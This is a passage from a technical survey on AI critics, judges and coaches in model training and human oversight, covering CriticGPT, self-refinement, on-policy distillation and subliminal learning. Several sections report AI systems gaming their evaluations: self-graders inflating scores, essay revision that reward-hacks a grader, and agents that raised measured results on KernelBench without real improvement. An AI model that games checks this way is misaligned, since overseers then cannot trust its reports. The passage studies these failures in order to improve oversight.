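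The requirement is less of a problem for tasks like those in IFEval, where a program can check a word limit however capable the model is. For other tasks, a predictor like the one in *Trust Functions* might replace the outcome check, but it would presumably have to learn from examples with known answers. The critics that helped the 70-billion-parameter Llama don't avoid the problem either, because the judge that compared revisions during their training was about as large as the model they advised.

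### Critiques as help for human graders

Earlier work on oversight gave critiques to people instead of to the model that wrote the answer. In a study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, paid labellers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were given eight critiques from a model. When a summary's writer had deliberately planted a flaw, labellers found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 71% and 73%, so the extra criticisms were mostly valid.

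This showed that critiques could make people more careful, but the labellers could have assessed these summaries well without help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to a harder task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors created much of the training data by adding subtle bugs to the code and then ranking critiques of it.

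CriticGPT caught more of these planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but it also invented more bugs. When contractors edited its critiques, the edited versions were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented problems.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it objected to an answer, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time, but the answers they reviewed weren't limited to those CriticGPT had objected to, so the two groups weren't equivalent.

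The most important test would be to train one policy on ratings people made with critiques and another on ratings made without them. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They also warned that critics could give human raters new, consistent biases, which would affect training as a judge's biases do.

Later studies give less reason to think such help improves people's verdicts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. Reading both arguments helped when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident even in the wrong ones.

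Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the participants' success with the model may have come from relying on their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models come to know nearly everything their supervisors know.

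Critiques may also make reviewers' opinions more alike. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers read the same AI critique of a submission and rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but a shared critique could hide real disagreement.

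Some studies do show a benefit from weaker critics. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered maths questions from China's university entrance exam less accurately than a small Qwen model, which was right 46.09% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 53.12% when they critiqued the model's answers, and to 56.25% when they assessed critiques of those answers.

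*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested which parts of an AI's assessment help people check facts. The AI fact-checker was more accurate than human raters overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those sentences, raters' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% when they saw only the AI's search results and quotations from the sources. This evidence improved raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong.

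When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Pointing people to something worth checking worked better than giving them a verdict, which supports the idea behind weak critics. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes critiques among the ways to help raters, but warns that a persuasive explanation may lead them to always defer to the AI.

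The benefit did not last as the raters gained experience. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them evidence on the difficult ones no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were on their own.

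## Wrong and biased advice from a coach

Bad advice can mislead a policy as well as a person. It affects the policy's weights through a different mechanism than a bad score does, so the same bias can have different effects depending on whether a model judges or coaches.

### One bias in both roles

Suppose a feedback model overrates long answers. Four answers to the catering question all deserve an 8, but as a judge the model gives the two long ones a 9. The mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the long answers an advantage of 1 and the short ones −1. Long answers become more common until every answer in a group gets the extra point and the scores tie. But if the bonus keeps growing with length, the longest answer always scores highest, and only the penalty for drifting from the original model, or a cap on length, limits how long the answers get.

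As a coach, the same model writes "add more detail". Suppose that at a point where the answer could end, the policy stops with probability 0.7, while a teacher that has read the advice stops with probability 0.3. Distillation moves the policy towards 0.3. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the original policy, the advice has no further effect once the policy gets there, so the policy drifts only as far as the original model would go when asked for more detail. Updating the teacher to match the policy removes that limit. The new teacher would stop with probability 0.3 even without the advice, and if the advice shifts the odds by the same factor as before, that probability falls to about 0.07.

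A person checking the judge's record would see only 8s and 9s, and would have to compare scores with lengths across many answers to find the bias. The coach's record is easier to check, because a simple search would show how often it asks for more detail, including on answers that already meet every criterion. Reading a few critiques might not be enough, since each request could look reasonable by itself.

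A coach's critique may fault a correct step (false criticism) or reveal the solution (answer leakage). A model that coaches itself may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes when writing (blind spots). If the coach also grades the results, scores may rise because the policy has learned to match the coach's preferences rather than because its answers have improved.

### Early evidence from self-refinement

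Two experiments from 2024 showed the last two problems in models that revised their own work. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences into English, then list the errors and revise the translations for up to ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with 5 points off for each major error and 1 for each minor one. They defined self-bias as how far, on average, a model's score for its own translation exceeded the true score.

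A human rater checked 50 translations from Yoruba before and after the ten rounds. Self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 for GPT-4 and from 9.62 to 17.6 for Google's Gemini, but the translations did not measurably improve. In one example, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as four rats that had developed diabetes. After two revisions, the translation still mentioned rats and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4's own score had risen from −11 to 0.

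Part of this growth may come from selection. The procedure kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score, and choosing the highest of several unreliable scores favours overrated answers even when the scorer has no preference for its own work. Xu and colleagues also had models pick the best of several translations, and Mixtral's self-bias rose from 12.4 with one candidate to 18.5 with 32. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounted for this uncertainty in scoring in four well-known papers on self-preference, the results of half the experiments were no longer statistically significant.

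Accurate outside feedback helped GPT-4 fix errors it had not been able to identify itself. When another model compared GPT-4's translation with a reference and reported only the location, type and severity of each error, GPT-4 corrected the mice example almost completely in two revisions.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 grade and suggest improvements to each of 23 college application essays, and another copy rewrite them, for five rounds. Three people rated every version using the same criteria. The model's scores rose far above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both continued to rise only for grammar and punctuation.

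A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier rounds, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the grader's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the grader saw different amounts of the history. The problem therefore came from the shared conversation as much as from the shared model. When GPT-4 was both writer and grader, the gap was smaller, and human ratings improved in later rounds.

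Neither experiment changed any weights, so they show how self-coaching can fail at inference but not what a policy would learn from it.

### Tests on newer models

The newer evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. A program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either as the draft's author or as a fresh copy that had not written it. Across four model families, models that had written the draft rejected good edits about as often as fresh copies did. However, the models only had to accept a valid correction, whereas GPT-4 failed to find the error in the mice example.

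Feedback from a program doesn't prevent reward hacking either. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly revised code to improve a measured result. On KernelBench, a set of tasks for speeding up GPU code, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the measurement without improving performance on the real task, as did 46.8% on a set of algorithm problems. No recent study appears to have repeated the essay experiment with human ratings and current models.

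Using one model as both coach and grader remains risky. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback on students' work written by models and by teaching assistants. Compared with human experts, the models scored their own feedback higher and the teaching assistants' feedback lower.

A grader can also miss real improvements. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that feedback led models to revise facts, completeness and logic more often, and style less often. The model comparing the versions favoured style changes and failed to recognise the better revisions. Such a grader would underrate a good coach, whereas GPT-3.5 had overrated its own coach.

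### False criticism during training

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how often a critic's claims are false and then trains a policy on the same critic's feedback. Its method, CriticOPD, addresses the problem that in ordinary on-policy distillation the teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote, including its mistakes. The paper tests this on 85 wrong student solutions to maths problems that the teacher could usually solve. The teacher succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it continued from near the end of the student's solution. Of the continuations from that late point, 35% ended in the student's wrong answer.

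The teacher was better at finding errors than at recovering from them. It listed the errors in these solutions without seeing the correct answer, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, checked each claim with the answer in its prompt. No matter how badly the teacher did when it continued the solution, between 73% and 81% of its claims were valid, so roughly a fifth to a quarter were false.

This test counts false claims but not missed errors, and the model that checked those claims belongs to the same family as the critic. The test also covers only wrong solutions. During training, a program lets correct solutions skip the critic, so false criticism can't make them worse, but a coach for creative writing or conversation doesn't have this protection.

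In training, the critic sees the correct answer and lists the errors in a wrong solution. The student keeps its text up to the end of the paragraph with the last listed error and rewrites the rest with the critique in its prompt. The teacher scores the new text with the critique in its own prompt, while the student learns to produce it without one. For a token $y_t$ of the new text, the advantage is

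$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)} + \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid h_t, c)}{\pi_T(y_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, $h_t$ the text so far and $c$ the critique. The first term is the same as in ordinary on-policy distillation, and the second is what the critique adds.

The second term can be large. The researchers compared short continuations that corrected an error with ones that carried it on. The corrections' advantage was higher by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it. A false critique has the same kind of influence. If a critique wrongly called for a factor of 12 and lowered the teacher's probability of the correct token, "12.5", from 0.9 to 0.3, the second term for that token would be log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1.

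CriticOPD still worked well with this imperfect critic. Over three training runs, it raised the average score of a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters on six maths benchmarks to 54.65%, compared with 50.08% for ordinary on-policy distillation. To see which part of the feedback mattered, the researchers varied it in a single run each:

| Feedback in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary on-policy distillation) | 50.18% |
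| The correct answer only | 48.67% |
| A generic request to check and redo the work | 53.11% |
| The critique without the correct answer | 53.72% |
| The critique and the correct answer | 54.57% |

The generic request produced two thirds of the full gain. It contained no false claims and no advice about the particular mistake, although the critic still chose where the rewrite began. The critique without the answer added only 0.6 points, which is close to the variation between runs. The details of a critique therefore mattered little here, which may be why so many false claims did little visible harm.

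The student's answers also nearly doubled in length, from an average of 5,300 tokens to 10,200, a side effect that nobody could have found by reading the critiques. If answers longer than 8,000 tokens counted as wrong, CriticOPD did worse than ordinary distillation. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the generic request scored slightly higher than the full feedback, 50.86% against 50.32%. The full feedback scored higher only when the student could write up to 32,000 tokens.

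Measuring the harm from false criticism itself would require training the same policy on accurate critiques and on deliberately corrupted ones, a comparison CriticOPD doesn't include. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer, with a teacher that read either correct reasoning or reasoning that might contain mistakes. The student scored 77.3% on the 2024 AIME with the correct reasoning and 76.9% with the other. But the teacher had the correct answer in both cases, and the student scored 76.8% when the teacher saw only the answer. Because the reasoning hardly affected the score, the experiment can't show that mistakes in the reasoning are harmless.

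### Answer leakage

CriticOPD instructs the critic not to reveal the answer, but the standard version then appends the correct answer to the feedback. Only the version without the answer filters out leaks, by deleting any listed error whose explanation contains the correct answer, unless the student had already written that answer. Comparisons using this version can isolate what the explanations contribute on their own.

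The answer helped alongside a critique, but with the answer alone the student did worse than with ordinary distillation. The researchers suggest that the student learned to state an answer without the reasoning that leads to it. An experiment in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), which required arithmetic in base 9, shows this more directly. Up to 89% of the student's calculations were in base 9 when the teacher had a full worked solution and slowly changed along with the student, but the share never reached 4% when the teacher had only the final result.

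Full solutions can cause leakage too. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie et al., 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 725 maths problems. The model solved 76.4% of them at least once in eight tries without help, 95.9% with a full solution, 99.4% with a plan, and 99.2% with a list of smaller problems. The paper then used the model with each kind of help as a teacher. On the 2025 AIME, students scored 56% when the teacher had full solutions, 56% when it had plans, and 63% when it had lists of smaller problems, compared with 66% for the baseline.

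The AIME has only 30 questions, and Robert and Qader warn that two runs with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points on such a test. The students' answers are stronger evidence. Some students had learned to write like a model that was given a solution, and they referred to "the given solution" even though they had received only the question.

In another test, Du and colleagues gave the teacher a diagram of the solution's steps and had it continue from points where it strongly disagreed with the student. Within 16 tokens, the continuations mentioned the diagram 507 times but showed recognisable signs of correcting a mistake only 64 times. Much of the strongest training signal therefore came from information that the student would never have.

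Critiques that only point out a mistake should leak less of the answer, but many critics, including Kara and Ersoy's, are given the correct answer. Measurements taken during training show that leakage can do harm, while measurements of the effects of false criticism mostly come from inference time.

### Blind spots when a model coaches itself

A critic that has seen the answer can't reveal much about blind spots, because it can tell from the answer that something is wrong. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Davion and Rui, 2026) includes a harder case. Davion and Rui trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on critiques from three sources: a larger model, the model itself with a program to check its corrections, and the model itself without one. Without the program, the model compared eight of its own attempts and treated the most common answer as correct.

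Critiques from all three sources raised accuracy on logic puzzles and on questions that combine several facts, but none made a detectable difference on hard maths. Self-coaching can therefore work without an answer key. As with repeated judgments, though, a majority vote can't remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

### Whether a critic's traits reach the policy

A coach might also pass on traits it never mentions in its advice. This concern comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's preference from text that seems unrelated to it. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers written by a model that likes elephants might come to like elephants too. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this works mainly when the teacher and the student started as the same model.

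A judge can pass a trait to a student through its preferences. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), by Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, a neutral student wrote lists of numbers, and a judge that had been told to love an animal chose between them. Training on those choices made the student favour the animal, and a second round sometimes strengthened the effect.

Kim and Choi (2026) found the same with GRPO in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge rewarded each list of numbers or invented syllables according to the probability it assigned to the text. The student picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, animal and method. The shifts were small, and the students had fewer than 2 billion parameters. With judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, transfer appeared in seven of twelve combinations and affected the student's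 answers in four, though not always in the direction the judge preferred.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a critic's hidden traits pass to a policy through its written critiques. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text and training. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) studies student models trained on a biased model's faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), on-policy distillation passed on a teacher's preference for bears. Much of the effect came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to animal words, but some remained when the researchers excluded those words.

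When the teacher is conditioned on feedback, a critique reaches the policy only through the teacher's probabilities. By design, the policy would learn a preference that the critique states openly, but a hidden preference would first have to change how the teacher behaves, and it is unknown whether it can. Davion and Rui do report that the source of the training text affects how the weights change. They compared the directions of the weight changes using a similarity score, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.66 between training on text from the model's two self-coaching versions, and 0.49 between training on text from the larger model and training on text the model wrote without a checking program. But the larger model also differed in ability and instructions, and the averages include worked solutions and reworded questions as well as critiques.

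Bad advice may also influence a model that only reads it in its prompt. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), goals spread from agent to agent through ordinary messages, without any change in the weights. They did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about such ideas.

### Filters, graders and human checks

Most filters for written feedback check whether it led to a correct answer. This removes advice that clearly fails, but a critique can contain a false claim and still lead to the right result. Davion and Rui publish a critique that passed their filter although its last line contradicts the rest. OPCD's rubric check, from *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), might catch such a critique, but the check depends on a model's judgement.

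Du and colleagues filter the training signal instead of the text. Where the teacher and the student strongly disagree, they measure how surprising the student finds the teacher's next few words, $L$, and multiply the signal by

$$w = \frac{L}{\beta}\, e^{\,1 - L/\beta}.$$

The weight peaks at 1 when $L$ equals the chosen constant $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a surprise of 4 gives a weight of 0.2. Words that the student already expects teach it little, and very surprising ones often depend on information it doesn't have. In a check of about 15,000 cases, 91% of those with a surprise of at least 4 involved leakage. A model trained with the full method solved 72.5% of competition problems at least once in eight tries, 6.7 percentage points more than with ordinary self-distillation. The method also changed what the teacher saw and the order of the problems, so the filter may account for only part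 of the gain.

A stricter safeguard, which works only for verifiable tasks, lets a program decide which answers to reinforce and uses the teacher only to adjust how strongly. *CEPO* (2026) describes such a rule, which keeps the adjustment within fixed limits. A misleading teacher could misplace some credit but could not turn a penalty into a reward.

There is better evidence for using independent graders. In the essay experiment, even a copy of the same model agreed with people when it hadn't seen the earlier rounds, so grading with a fresh prompt is an easy first step. A grader from another model family is safer still. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared models' scores with expert ratings and found that some models favoured their whole family. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of preferences in any combination where the judge and student came from different families. Neither precaution helps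 if all the graders favour style over substance. The same concern applies to the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which GPT-4o had several roles.

Human ratings exposed the problem in both of the 2024 experiments, and *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* recommends comparing a model's scores with expert ratings on a representative sample. People would need to check a coach's advice as well as the final answers. CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented problems after contractors edited them, but no one has trained one policy on a coach's edited advice and another on the unedited version to see how much the editing helps.
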